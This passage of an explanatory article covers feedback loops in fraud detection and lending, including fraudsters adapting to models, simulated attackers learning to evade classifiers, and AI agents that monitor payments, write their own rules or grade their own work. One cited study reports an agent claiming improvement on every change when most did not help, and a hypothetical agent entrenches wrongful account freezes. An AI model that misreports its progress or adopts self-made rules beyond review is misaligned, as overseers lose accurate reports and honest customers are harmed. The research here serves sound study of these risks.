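| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.336 | 0.159 |
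| 0.15 (true value) | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 0.225 (half as much again) | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from random acceptances) | 0.337 | 0.363 |

Setting the value too low brought the model closer to the stable one, but it also removes the guarantee, because some true probabilities may then lie outside their intervals. The loss hardly changed in any row, which suggests that a model's distance from the stable one is a poor guide to how well a lender will do. In versions where scores responded more strongly, an existing method that fills in the missing outcomes also matched the loss of the lender that saw every outcome, although its model was further from the stable one. The researchers did not report how many refused applicants would have repaid, which matters more to the applicants than the loss or the distance from the stable model.

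Filling in refused applicants' outcomes with predictions can also distort the comparison between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that the error in each group's estimated repayment rate is its refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among those refused. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of one group and 20% of another, and overestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by ten percentage points in both. It then overestimates the groups' overall repayment rates by six points and two points, so its estimate of the gap between them is off by four points.

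### Gradual and sudden responses

The theorem requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the population. This is reasonable for applicants who pay down a card balance, because each further reduction costs them money, but less so near a threshold, where a tiny change in the forecast determines whether someone gets a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds can break the assumption. In their simulation, scores respond to the forecast rather than the decision, so an applicant refused at 49% is affected almost as much as one accepted at 51%, although only the second has a loan to repay.

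Fraudsters fit the theorem less well because they can switch methods at once. Perdomo and colleagues list fraud detection as an application of performative prediction, but one of their counterexamples describes it better. Suppose thieves use an anonymising service whenever the model forecasts that less than 50% of the service's payments will be fraudulent, and that every payment through it is then fraudulent. When the forecast is 50% or more, the thieves leave and all the remaining payments are legitimate. No forecast is stable, so even if the firm releases enough blocked payments to see these changes, a model retrained on the latest batch will forecast 100%, then 0%, then 100% again.

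Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a firm can avoid this by choosing at random among its successive models. The result holds however people respond, as long as the training method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the example, retraining on all past data instead of the latest batch moves the forecast towards 50%, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the data collected. But a 50% forecast doesn't help the firm decide whether to block a payment. The proof also assumes that the firm sees outcomes from the population as it responds to each model, so a firm that blocks payments would have to let some of them through at random to apply the result.

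The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same population both times. This fits fraud poorly, because thieves who have found a way around a model will still remember it if the firm withdraws the model for a year and then redeploys it. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on every model deployed so far.

In lending, a sudden response can create more than one stable model. Suppose a lender charges a high interest rate when it forecasts a default rate above 20%, and a low rate otherwise. If 25% of borrowers default at the high rate but only 10% of the same borrowers would at the low rate, forecasts of 25% and 10% are both stable and accurate once deployed. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a simple test for stability in which the lender would collect data under current conditions,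 retrain, and check whether the new model is any better. A lender that starts with a forecast of 25% will pass this test every time while overcharging people who could have repaid a cheaper loan.

The lender would have to offer some of those borrowers the low rate to discover its mistake. Miller and colleagues propose a more general version of this. The firm first deploys different models to learn how the population responds, then chooses the model with the lowest predicted loss.

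## What do fraudsters learn from the decisions?

A thief who pays with a stolen card knows that the payment is fraudulent and finds out within seconds whether it went through. The firm knows its own decision but may wait months for a dispute, and it never gets one for a payment it blocked. The thief therefore gets a complete labelled example from every attempt, while the firm gets one only from attempts that succeed. When fraudsters use what they learn to avoid detection, the data change, which researchers call adversarial drift.

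In card testing, criminals make small payments solely to learn which stolen cards still work before they attempt larger thefts. According to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*, Stripe says it reduced card testing by 80% over two years while its annual payment volume roughly doubled to more than $1 trillion. Stripe had to develop its own labels for these payments because the card networks don't provide any.

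### A game between detector and evader

Engineers can prepare for ordinary drift by giving recent data more weight. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued that this isn't enough when the data change in response to the model itself. They described detection as a game in which the detector chooses a classifier and the adversary then chooses how to disguise each malicious case. Every change to a feature reduces the adversary's gain from getting through, so the adversary looks for the disguise that works with the smallest reduction and uses it only if some gain remains.

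Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised, but all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The researchers then built a filter that also considers which original spam messages a spammer would have altered to produce the one it received. Against the same attack, it missed 93 spam messages, without blocking any more legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the new filter missed 164 messages and the standard filter missed 408.

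When both sides kept responding to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words that were typical of legitimate mail. Those words then appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as a sign of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. After another round they were typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The cycle probably arose in part because each filter learned only from the latest round. A filter that also learned from older rounds would have had evidence against both sets of words.

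Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn from the classifier's responses. They found efficient ways to attack linear classifiers, which compute a score by adding up weighted features, and demonstrated them on spam. Keeping a simple model's weights secret is therefore weak protection if an outsider can make many attempts.

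### Applicants who adjust their answers

Loan applicants also adapt, though usually less drastically. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) models this behaviour together with selective labels, meaning that the lender observes repayment only if it approves the loan. In the model, the lender announces a rule, and each applicant can change their features by a limited amount to satisfy it. Repayment depends on the original features, which the lender never sees.

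Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60, and applicants can raise their scores by up to five points without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender sets the cutoff at 65, applicants with true scores between 60 and 65 raise their scores to 65, and those below 60 can't reach it. The lender then approves exactly the people it wants. Nobody above 65 had a reason to change their score, so the lender can safely learn from their repayments and ignore those of people who scored exactly 65.

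The lender doesn't know the right cutoff at the start, so it has to learn the cutoff from these unaltered cases. Harris and colleagues prove that its total loss, compared with that of a lender to whom everyone told the truth, grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants. The guarantee requires a varied population, and the loss is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features. The lender could instead begin by approving everyone for a while. Applicants would then have no reason to change their features, but the total loss would grow faster, roughly with the number of applicants to the power of two-thirds.

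These guarantees assume that applicants arrive at random, but fraudsters choose when to attack and what to try. The bound for that case is T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for T applicants and d features. With 50 features and a million applicants, this is about 767,000 before constants, so it rules out very little. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) studies a related problem in which labels take a lot of work to get, as they do when investigators have to check each case. A learner that sees only altered features may request labels from which it learns almost nothing.

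### Features that stop working

Pombal and colleagues simulated how fraudsters adapt, using the bank's account applications from their study of false fraud labels. They divided applicants into two artificial groups and added two synthetic features that made fraud easier to detect in one of them. They trained fifty models on the first six months of data. In the last two months, they made the features useless, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to hide these signs of fraud.

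The models that performed best before the change did worse after it than models that had never had the two features, and they also treated the groups less equally. They had relied so heavily on those features that they failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. A firm that picked its model from past results would therefore have chosen badly. Pombal and colleagues decided how completely the features would fail, so the experiment can't show how much performance would fall when real fraudsters adapt. But it gives firms a reason to test how a model performs without the features that fraudsters could most easily change.

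### An attacker that learns from responses

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker can gain from the decisions alone. Their simulated attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. The attacker chooses the parts of a payment that a fraudster could control and earns a reward if the payment goes through. It doesn't know the model's parameters or the card's history.

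They compared it with an attacker that imitates honest payments but learns nothing from the responses. The targets were a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network, each paired with a rule against extreme values. The data included artificial payments from a generator and real European card payments from 2013. In the results below, the attacker could not see or control the card and shop histories in the artificial data, or a random half of the features in the real data. The last column averages over 4,000 attempts.

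| Data and model | Recall on ordinary fraud | Success by imitation | Success by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random forest | 0.82 | 26% | 28% |
| Artificial, neural network | 0.81 | 33% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 0.91 | 71% | 89% |
| Real, neural network | 0.90 | 41% | 95% |

The two models caught ordinary fraud about equally well on the artificial payments, but the learning attacker got 97% of its payments past one and 28% past the other. A model's recall on past fraud is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

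Limiting an attacker's attempts can help, depending on the model. When the attacker controlled every feature of the artificial payments, its success rate against the random forest was 15% over the first 300 attempts and 75% over 4,000. Against the neural network, it was already 72% over the first 300. Stripe introduced dozens of limits on how many requests its system processes in a short period, and credits them with blocking nearly 40 million card-testing payments in a year.

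The simulation favoured the attacker, which got immediate responses, could try as often as it liked, and faced models that were never retrained. Lunghi and colleagues also left out categorical features, and say the method isn't an immediate threat to any real system. They are now studying models that rely mainly on features an attacker can't control or see.

### Giving more weight to cases near the line

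*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system used by Amazon that adapts continuously. The system combines risk scores from several models to decide whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator, and it adjusts the weight of each score whenever it receives a newly labelled order.

An order passes if its probability of fraud is below

(vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f),

where v is the order's value, m the profit margin, d the share of the value lost to fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. If the margin is 10%, the loss is 90%, an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $20, a $500 order passes below a 14% risk and a $50 order below 43%.

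Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe for this line and gather just below it, so their system gives each labelled order a weight of βe^(−αD). Here D is the order's distance from the line, and α and β are settings the engineers choose. If α makes the weight halve with every ten points of distance, a fraud 30 points away gets an eighth of the weight of one on the line. The system can also gradually give older orders less weight.

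They report a visible fall in missed fraud after Amazon deployed the system, but give no figures and don't explain how they estimated what the losses would otherwise have been. They also ran a synthetic test with two risk scores, one nearly perfect and the other nearly random, which swapped roles partway through. A version with fixed weights never recovered, but both adaptive versions did, and the one that forgot old data recovered faster. The test shows that the system can adjust to a sudden change, but nobody in it was trying to evade the system, so it is weak evidence of whether the extra weight near the line works against people who are.

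### How late labels help the evader

An adaptive system still has to wait for labels. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, measured the harm from that delay when a fraud ring uses the same device with many cards in a short burst. Bourla divided a real set of online payments among several simulated banks, which could warn each other about devices with confirmed fraud. The test period contained 300 payments by rings.

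If banks confirmed fraud one day after each payment, 78% of the 300 ring payments occurred before any bank had confirmed the ring. With a seven-day delay, 89% did. Even perfect sharing of confirmed fraud could therefore have helped with at most 66 payments in the first case and 33 in the second. Both delays are short compared with the 120 days that cardholders generally have to dispute a payment.

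The main model still caught some of the other payments, since it detected 52% of ring fraud from other features. But learning from confirmed cases added little. With ten banks, 39 ring payments came after another bank had confirmed the ring. A bank acting alone caught 19 of them, and one that received warnings caught 28. The advantage of sharing disappeared when rings changed devices. These numbers are small and come from simulated banks, but any model that learns only from disputes will learn about a ring too late if the ring finishes before the first dispute.

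### Adaptation or selection?

At Stripe, a retrained model did worse mainly because the first model had removed most of the fraud from the data, though engineers often blame such declines on fraudsters adapting. A firm can distinguish the two causes by keeping an old model unchanged and testing it on payments from before and after the decline. The test has to include randomly released payments, weighted by their propensities, so that it represents all attempted payments, not just the allowed ones.

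In Manapat's example of a million payments, 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds scored above the blocking threshold, so recall was 0.89. If the same weighted calculation gives 0.89 a year later, fraudsters haven't become better at getting past the old model, and a new model's poor results probably come from its training data. If only 50,000 of 90,000 frauds now score above the threshold, recall has fallen to 0.56 and the fraud has changed.

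If disputes on allowed payments double, fraud may have become twice as common, or some of it may have moved below the threshold. The released payments distinguish these explanations, because the estimated amount of fraud above the threshold also doubles if fraud has become twice as common.

A firm that releases no blocked payments can still run a partial check. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) points out that if only recorded features determine which outcomes are visible, selection can distort recall and AUC but not calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. Suppose the system allowed every payment that scored between 30 and 40 in two periods, and the share that was fraudulent rose from 2% to 5%. The system's blocking can't explain the rise. The check fails if human reviewers also stopped some payments for unrecorded reasons, and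 it covers only scores that the system allows.

Neither test shows that fraudsters changed on purpose. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a way to narrow down the cause, which firms could apply to weighted payments. A firm would compare the features of fraudulent payments in the two periods, then do the same for honest payments. If neither set of features has changed, only the fraud rate has changed. If honest payments look the same but fraudulent ones moved away from the features the model relies on soon after the firm deployed it, adaptation is the most likely explanation, although a new source of stolen cards could produce a similar pattern. The firm could get stronger evidence by introducing its next model at randomly selected shops and checking whether fraud changes more there.

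These comparisons need a lot of released payments. In the earlier calculation, a budget of $10,000 a month paid for about 125 releases. If precision fell from 80% to 70% between one month and the next, the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. Comparing two quarters would reduce the standard error to 3.1 points, which is small enough to detect the change, but the firm would have to wait for the second quarter to end and then for the disputes to come in.

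Faster methods avoid labels by making assumptions about how fraudsters behave. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) assumes that honest behaviour drifts gradually and keeps its usual relationship to its surroundings, while an attack breaks that relationship abruptly. If those assumptions hold, one fixed threshold can catch attacks and tolerate drift. But a patient fraudster could change gradually, and a marketing campaign can produce a sudden rush of honest payments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a more basic limit, which is that a detector that looks only at features cannot catch fraudulent payments that keep the statistical profile of legitimate ones.

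### What each defence costs

One defence is to withhold the reason for a refusal. Stripe tells merchants to present a generic decline to the customer when it declines a payment for suspected fraud. Fraudsters still see the decision, which was all the attacker needed in the study by Lunghi and colleagues. Withholding the reason also gives honest customers no help in fixing whatever triggered the refusal.

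Lenders have less freedom to be vague, because in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the reasons. Disclosing reasons, like offering recourse, does the least damage when the reasons concern things that cause people to repay, so a lender that can't safely disclose its reasons may be relying on the wrong features.

Firms can also retrain more often, so that a successful trick works for less time. American Banker reports that Stripe updates its risk systems for card testing every day. But the newest payments have the least reliable labels. If a firm retrains when cardholders have disputed only 100 of 1,000 frauds of a new kind, and treats the other 900 as legitimate, the model learns a fraud rate of 10% for payments that are all fraudulent. Frequent retraining also lets attackers who corrupt the training data affect the model sooner.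 And as the spam game showed, a system that discards old data too quickly can become vulnerable again to tricks it had learned to stop.

Random release creates a weakness of its own if every attempt gets a new draw. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) gives the general argument that if a randomised defence stops an attempt with probability p, it stops all N independent attempts with probability p^N. If each attempt has a 5% chance of release, a thief who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

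Tying the random draw to the account or card is safer than making a new one for each checkout session. The firm could calculate the draw from the card number and a secret key. Every attempt with that card then gets the same answer, so the chance of release stays at 5% however often the thief tries. *ADS-C* (2026) uses the same principle to stop people from using a model's answers to copy it. It fixes the random choice for each input, so repeating an input reveals nothing new.

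However, a card selected for release would stay selected, so a thief who noticed could keep using it. The firm can prevent this by releasing only the first suspicious payment on each card, though its estimates then cover only those payments. A fraud ring with hundreds of cards also gets hundreds of chances to be selected. The firm should therefore base the draw on whatever fraudsters find hardest to replace, which may be the account or device rather than the card.

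## What changes when the monitor is an AI agent?

A scoring model changes only when engineers retrain it, so its mistakes usually take months to affect its later decisions. A monitoring agent can also keep notes, look up old cases and, in some designs, edit its own rules, so one decision can influence the next within minutes. An agent's decisions can return to it by four routes:

1. Its verdict becomes a training label.
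2. Its case notes enter a memory that it later consults.
3. It rewrites the rules or instructions it works from.
4. It chooses which evidence to collect, and therefore what the files contain.

### One wrongly frozen account

In a hypothetical case, a bank customer receives $9,000 from her brother abroad and sends $8,500 to a builder the same afternoon. Criminals move stolen money through other people's accounts in much the same way, so the bank's AI agent freezes her account, although she has done nothing wrong.

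When an AI agent closes a case as fraud, engineers use that verdict to train the next model. With ordinary models, recording blocked cases as fraud already entrenches errors. An agent also writes an explanation in the case file, so anyone who checks the label may mistake the agent's opinion for an investigator's finding.

The agent also files a note describing the account as a channel for stolen money. When another customer forwards a foreign transfer, the agent retrieves the note and treats it as a precedent. If it freezes that account too, it will find two such notes next time. If the agent picked one similar past case at random, copied the verdict and filed the result, its memory would work like the urn in the police patrol example. The first few cases would largely determine the long-run share of freezes, regardless of how many customers were criminals.

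After several such cases, the agent writes a rule to freeze any account that forwards more than 80% of a foreign transfer on the same day. The mistake now affects every customer who fits the rule, including those whose cases have nothing else in common with the first.

The builder's invoice would have cleared the customer, but an agent with a rule has less reason to ask for one. Suppose 1,000 customers fit the rule, 900 of them are honest, and 80% of the honest ones could produce an invoice. An agent that asks everyone clears 720 people. One that asks a random tenth clears about 72 and leaves about 828 honest customers frozen. A model trained on those files would learn that hardly any of them had invoices, because an empty field can mean that the customer had none or that the agent never asked. The bank can tell these apart only if it logs the agent's requests as well as the replies.

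If the customer complains and the bank unfreezes her account, somebody still has to correct the label, remove the note and withdraw the rule.

### Learning only from confirmed outcomes

One way to control these routes is to let the agent learn only from confirmed outcomes. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model reads each payment along with up to 15 of the customer's earlier ones and rates its risk from 1 to 5. The system blocks payments rated 4 or 5.

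The language model never changes, but once a week a second agent studies outcomes from at least two weeks earlier and suggests conditions that might identify the system's errors, such as a minimum amount combined with one or two other features. Fixed code turns the suggestions into rules, tests them on past payments and adopts at most five new blocking rules a week. The rules can only block some level 3 payments or release some at level 4, so they can't overturn the model's most confident decisions.

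The tests are designed to reject rules that were just lucky. The code calculates a cautious lower estimate of a rule's precision on the extra payments it would block, and this estimate must exceed 1.15 times the language model's precision. If the model's precision is 0.40, the estimate must exceed 0.46. A rule that caught five frauds in eight payments has a lower estimate of 0.45 and fails, while one that caught ten in 16 has an estimate of 0.50 and passes this test.

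Release rules are harder to test because the system doesn't learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate. It therefore judges level 4 payments by similar level 3 payments that it allowed, which is a form of reject inference.

Tan and colleagues replayed 16,140 payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent, and compared the system with CatBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model. The last three columns show the difference, in percentage points, from a CatBoost model that engineers trained once:

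| System | Payments blocked | Precision | Recall | Share of fraud value caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained once | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | 5.0% | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Language model alone | 6.0% | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 |
| Language model with untested written lessons | 14.8% | −13.3 | +23.5 | +26.1 |
| SR-Fraud | 6.1% | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 |

SR-Fraud's recall is higher partly because it blocks more payments than CatBoost does. When the monthly retrained CatBoost blocked the same number, SR-Fraud led by only 3.1 points on precision and 3.7 on recall, and neither difference was statistically significant.

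The weekly learning also contributed less than the table suggests. SR-Fraud had built its first rules from earlier data before the replay began, and keeping them fixed for all nine weeks would have reduced recall by only 0.5 points and the share of fraud value caught by 4.3 points. In the eighth week, 206 of 235 frauds came from a coordinated attack, but its outcomes would have arrived too late for the system to learn from them during the replay. The language model still caught far more of the attack than CatBoost did, because its input showed the burst in customers' recent payments.

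The version with untested written lessons received the same evidence as SR-Fraud, but each week it rewrote a document of lessons that went straight into its instructions. With two other language models, this version blocked 32% and 41% of payments. Its evidence included frauds it had missed but no payments it had wrongly blocked, which probably pushed the lessons towards more blocking.

### What a replay leaves out

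A replay of recorded payments can't show how such a system would affect its own data in live use. Coinbase's existing filters had allowed all 16,140 payments, so the outcome of each payment was on file even if SR-Fraud would have blocked it. Payments that SR-Fraud would have blocked also stayed in the customers' histories, which the language model could use as input when assessing later payments. The fraudsters in the data had faced a different system and couldn't respond to SR-Fraud.

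The adopted rules would make the biggest difference. Tan and colleagues point out that nobody sees the outcomes of the payments a rule blocks. In the replay, the system dropped two rules when later evidence counted against them. A live system would probably have less of that evidence, so a bad rule could last longer.

The replay did let the researchers check the release rules. When they replaced the level 3 stand-ins with the true outcomes, the system released slightly fewer payments and its recall rose by 2.7 points. The stand-ins had therefore made blocked payments look a little too safe. But this check covers only payments that the earlier filters had allowed, and the payments those filters stopped may be much riskier.

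An agent can also change for reasons unrelated to its past decisions. When the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, the language model's recall without any rules fell 22 points. A firm that doesn't record which model made each decision could mistake such a change for a feedback loop or for fraudsters adapting.

### Old cases as evidence

What an agent reads about a customer can strongly affect its decisions. In another test, Tan and colleagues took 5,650 payments by customers with at least three earlier payments and replaced each customer's history with a different customer's. The share of payments the language model blocked rose from 4.5% to 61%. They didn't test case notes, but a misleading note could plausibly have a similar effect.

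Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe a system designed to use past cases as evidence. Banks' monitoring software produces large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering, and staff decide which to dismiss, monitor or escalate. For each alert, the system retrieves relevant policies, customer records, transactions and similar past cases, including the decisions made in them where available. A language model then recommends what to do and cites the retrieved documents. Separate code rejects citations to documents that don't exist, and amounts or dates that don't match the evidence.

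On synthetic alerts, the system's F1 score for escalation was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the best conventional model and 0.41 for a language model without retrieval. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. About 98% of the system's citations referred to documents it had retrieved.

If the memory contains the wrongly frozen account, the model can cite it accurately, pass those checks and still make a wrong decision. Torres and colleagues also run what they call counterfactual checks, in which they change or remove a piece of evidence and see whether the recommendation and explanation change accordingly. These checks test whether the explanation matches the decision, but they don't estimate what would have happened if the bank had decided differently. The memory held only cases from the training period, so the system's own decisions never entered it. The experiment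 therefore shows how useful a case memory can be, but not what happens when an agent fills the memory itself.

### A detector that rewrites its own program

*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets language models write the fraud detector. One agent summarises the data, a second writes a program that trains a model, and a third revises the program for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the third agent critiques the last result and then edits the code, for example by changing the threshold, adding features or switching algorithms. Fixed code scores each version on data held out from training, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

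On a set of e-commerce payments, the first program had an F1 of 0.49 because only about a third of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. The critique attributed this to a setting that gave each fraud about 28 times the weight of an honest payment. The next version raised F1 to 0.69. A later one reached 0.77 but caught only 72% of the fraud, below the system's target of 75%, so the system kept the earlier version. A language model had chosen that target after reading a summary of the data, so the system had partly set its own standard.

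SAGE outperformed five alternatives, including human data scientists and automated tools, in 24 of 25 comparisons across five datasets. But the datasets were fixed and the researchers split them at random, so no version of the program determined which outcomes the next version could learn from.

If the labels used for scoring contain an error, more rounds of revision can't correct it, because the system will tend to keep edits that reproduce the error. One of SAGE's datasets came from a telecoms operator whose fraud investigators had labelled the records. If they had mostly examined accounts that an older system had flagged, SAGE would have partly learned to copy that system's decisions.

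### Agents that grade their own work

When outcomes are missing or late, a firm may let the agent judge its own progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a website to attract more signups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up after each change. Over nine runs of six changes each, the agent reported an improvement all 54 times, but 56% of the changes had no effect or reduced signups.

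The runs differed in who decided whether to keep each change. With three runs per method, the average number of signups started at 33.3 and then developed as follows:

| Who or what decided | Highest point | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's signup count | 113.0 | 113.0 |

(The last method can't lose ground, because it rejects any change that doesn't increase signups.)

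In one run where the agent graded itself, its first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and similar features, as standard marketing advice recommends, and signups fell to 91 while it kept reporting progress.

The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It made no such errors on a second task, where success meant meeting requirements it could check by reading the page. Its errors on the first task therefore came from not knowing what visitors would do. Three runs per method are too few for precise estimates, but the same lack of information is a problem in fraud review. A second model that reviews an agent's case file may notice a contradiction or a missing document, but it can't tell from the file whether a customer whose account was frozen was honest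 if the agent never collected the evidence.

Measured outcomes can mislead too. When the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, the simulator counted the extra signups as an improvement, even though some might have been worthless. Similarly, a fraud agent judged only on chargebacks would do best by blocking every payment.

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system called Steward, built on the principle that only fixed code may measure outcomes. Nine agents ran a practice account of $100,000 for 102 trading days in 2026, and code compared their trades and forecasts with later market prices. Once a quarter, one agent could propose up to three changes to the instructions of six of the nine. Each proposal had to cite a number from the record, and code accepted or rejected the proposal. No proposal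 could change the risk limits, the order calculations or the instructions of the two agents that enforced discipline.

The agent that reviewed trades each evening graded 134 of 163 sales as correct. But the shares that the agents had chosen to sell made a profit of $800 and then gained another $19,900 after the sale. An agent learning from its own grades would have had little reason to change how it sold.

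But Steward doesn't fully separate the agents' opinions from the outcomes, because the quarterly review uses the causes that the evening agent assigns to each purchase it considers wrong. The checks on proposals have limits too. In its second quarter, the system accepted an instruction to act on opportunities that it had missed on three or more evenings. Feng and colleagues replayed 20 decisions where the instruction applied and found the new wording in five of them, but the agent identified no more of the repeated misses than before. The instruction relied on a count of past misses that the agent never received.

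Fraud systems can copy only part of this design. An investor can look up the price of a share after selling it, but a bank has no record of what a customer would have done if it hadn't frozen their account. Fixed code can therefore grade only the cases whose outcomes the bank knows.

### What an absent instruction would have done

Firms often respond to an agent's mistake by adding an instruction. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) examines what firms can learn from transcripts of an agent's past sessions about which instructions to keep. The paper's main example is a coding agent, but its model could also describe an agent that investigates accounts.

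Reviewers can tell from a transcript whether the agent followed an instruction in its file, and sometimes whether following it did harm. They can't tell what the agent would have done with an instruction that wasn't there, just as a lender can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. They notice the omission only when something goes wrong and they recognise what was missing.

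Liu and colleagues prove that deleting the instructions an agent most often ignores can remove a helpful instruction with near certainty as transcripts accumulate, because how often an agent follows an instruction doesn't show how much the instruction helps. Suppose the bank's agent asks for an invoice in only 30% of the cases where its instructions require one, but obeys the rule on same-day transfers 95% of the time. The invoice instruction would be deleted because it is followed less often, even though it could have cleared the customer.

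The bank might then take a long time to discover its mistake. In the model, the chance that a session reveals a missing instruction equals the chance that the instruction is relevant times the chance that a reviewer notices the gap. If the invoice request matters in 2% of cases and reviewers notice 5% of the resulting mistakes, they see one sign of the problem per 1,000 cases on average. The researchers give conditions under which the best policy is to wait for two signs within a set period before adding an instruction. That would take at least 2,000 cases on average.

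Keeping every instruction can also make an agent less likely to follow the relevant ones. In an experiment with writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of the relevant instructions in a file of 40. When the researchers loaded all 3,200 instructions in their collection, it followed only 5% of the same relevant ones. A bank that adds a rule after every mistaken freeze could therefore make its agent more likely to break the rules that prevent other mistakes.

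### Can an agent recover the missing outcomes?

Agents could also weaken the feedback loop, because they can look for evidence that isn't in a scoring model's inputs. A bank's agent could message the customer behind each blocked payment, ask for documents and check related accounts.

Investigating with an AI agent could be much cheaper than letting fraud through. Tan and colleagues calculate that one payment decision by a commercial language model costs about 1.8 cents. An investigation with 20 such calls would cost about 36 cents, not counting staff time or the cost of contacting the customer. The $10,000 monthly budget that covered 125 released payments in the earlier example would cover about 27,000 of these investigations.

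The replies could reveal a lot even if most customers didn't answer. In Manapat's example, the system blocks 100,000 payments, of which 80,000 are fraudulent. Suppose the card-issuing banks contact every cardholder. If 60% of the honest buyers confirm their payments and 30% of the fraud victims deny theirs, the banks learn of 12,000 legitimate payments and 24,000 frauds. If the replies are truthful, the system's precision must be between 0.24 and 0.88. Without them, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

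Precision estimated from the replies alone would be 0.67, below the true 0.80, because honest buyers answered more often. The banks could narrow the range by having staff phone a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Some answers would still be wrong, since a thief who controls a customer's account may be able to reply from it, and a scam victim may insist that a payment is genuine. An agent can obtain payslips and bank statements for refused loans, but there is no repayment outcome to find because the loans were never made.

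If the agent contacts customers only when it is unsure, it learns nothing about its confident mistakes. In the illustration, it was confident enough to freeze the account without asking for an invoice. Fixed code could instead select blocked cases at random for contact and record each case's chance of selection. The bank could then weight the customers' answers as it would weight released payments, without letting any payment through. This would be especially useful to a bank that has replaced its reviewers with one agent, because the bank could no longer learn from differences between reviewers.

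The idea that agents could collect missing outcomes is still mostly untested. Torres and colleagues describe a system that can recommend requesting missing information or checking related accounts, but they evaluated its decisions and explanations, not whether those steps would have uncovered anything.

Field evidence from banks mostly concerns adoption. The Cambridge survey counts firms that use agents but doesn't track what the agents do. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American non-profit FinRegLab, draws on interviews across the industry. It finds adoption hard to gauge, partly because firms use the word "agent" for different things. It also reports that many financial firms first deployed generative AI as an assistant and left the final sign-off to staff, which gives people a chance to catch a wrong verdict before it becomes a label or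 a precedent. Neither source measures how often staff catch these errors. The technical studies used Coinbase's recorded payments, synthetic alerts and fixed datasets, so none measures the feedback loop in a working bank.

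## When is the evidence good enough for a system to act alone?

A firm that lets a model approve or block payments without review needs to know how often the model is wrong now. Jie Deng's *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (August 2026) treats this as separate from how well the model ranked past payments.

In Deng's framework, a model gives each payment a fraud score, and two thresholds divide the scores into three regions. The system approves payments in the lowest region and blocks those in the highest, and analysts decide the rest. For each automatic action, the firm sets a limit on errors, such as 1% fraud among automatically approved payments. Analysts decide every payment in a region until there is enough evidence that automating those decisions would keep errors within the limit.

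A model's ability to rank payments by risk is not enough evidence to let it act alone. If fraud doubles at every score, the model still ranks payments as well as before, but the automatically approved payments contain twice as much fraud.

### Why past outcomes can't certify current decisions

Deng proves that past data alone can't guarantee that today's error rate is below any limit. The payments that the system approves today have no outcomes yet, so they could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent. The scores, decisions and past outcomes would be the same in either case, so any procedure that relies on those records would approve the same payments. If those payments were all fraudulent, every approval would be an error, and the procedure could avoid that risk only by never automating anything.

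The second world is absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how fast the error rate can rise. The firm can't base that assumption on current scores, because the scores still look normal when fraudsters learn to imitate honest customers.

### What the certificate requires

Deng's certificate combines random audits with an explicit assumption about change. Analysts audit each payment with a known probability, which is the same for every payment in a region. In each period, the firm then does the following:

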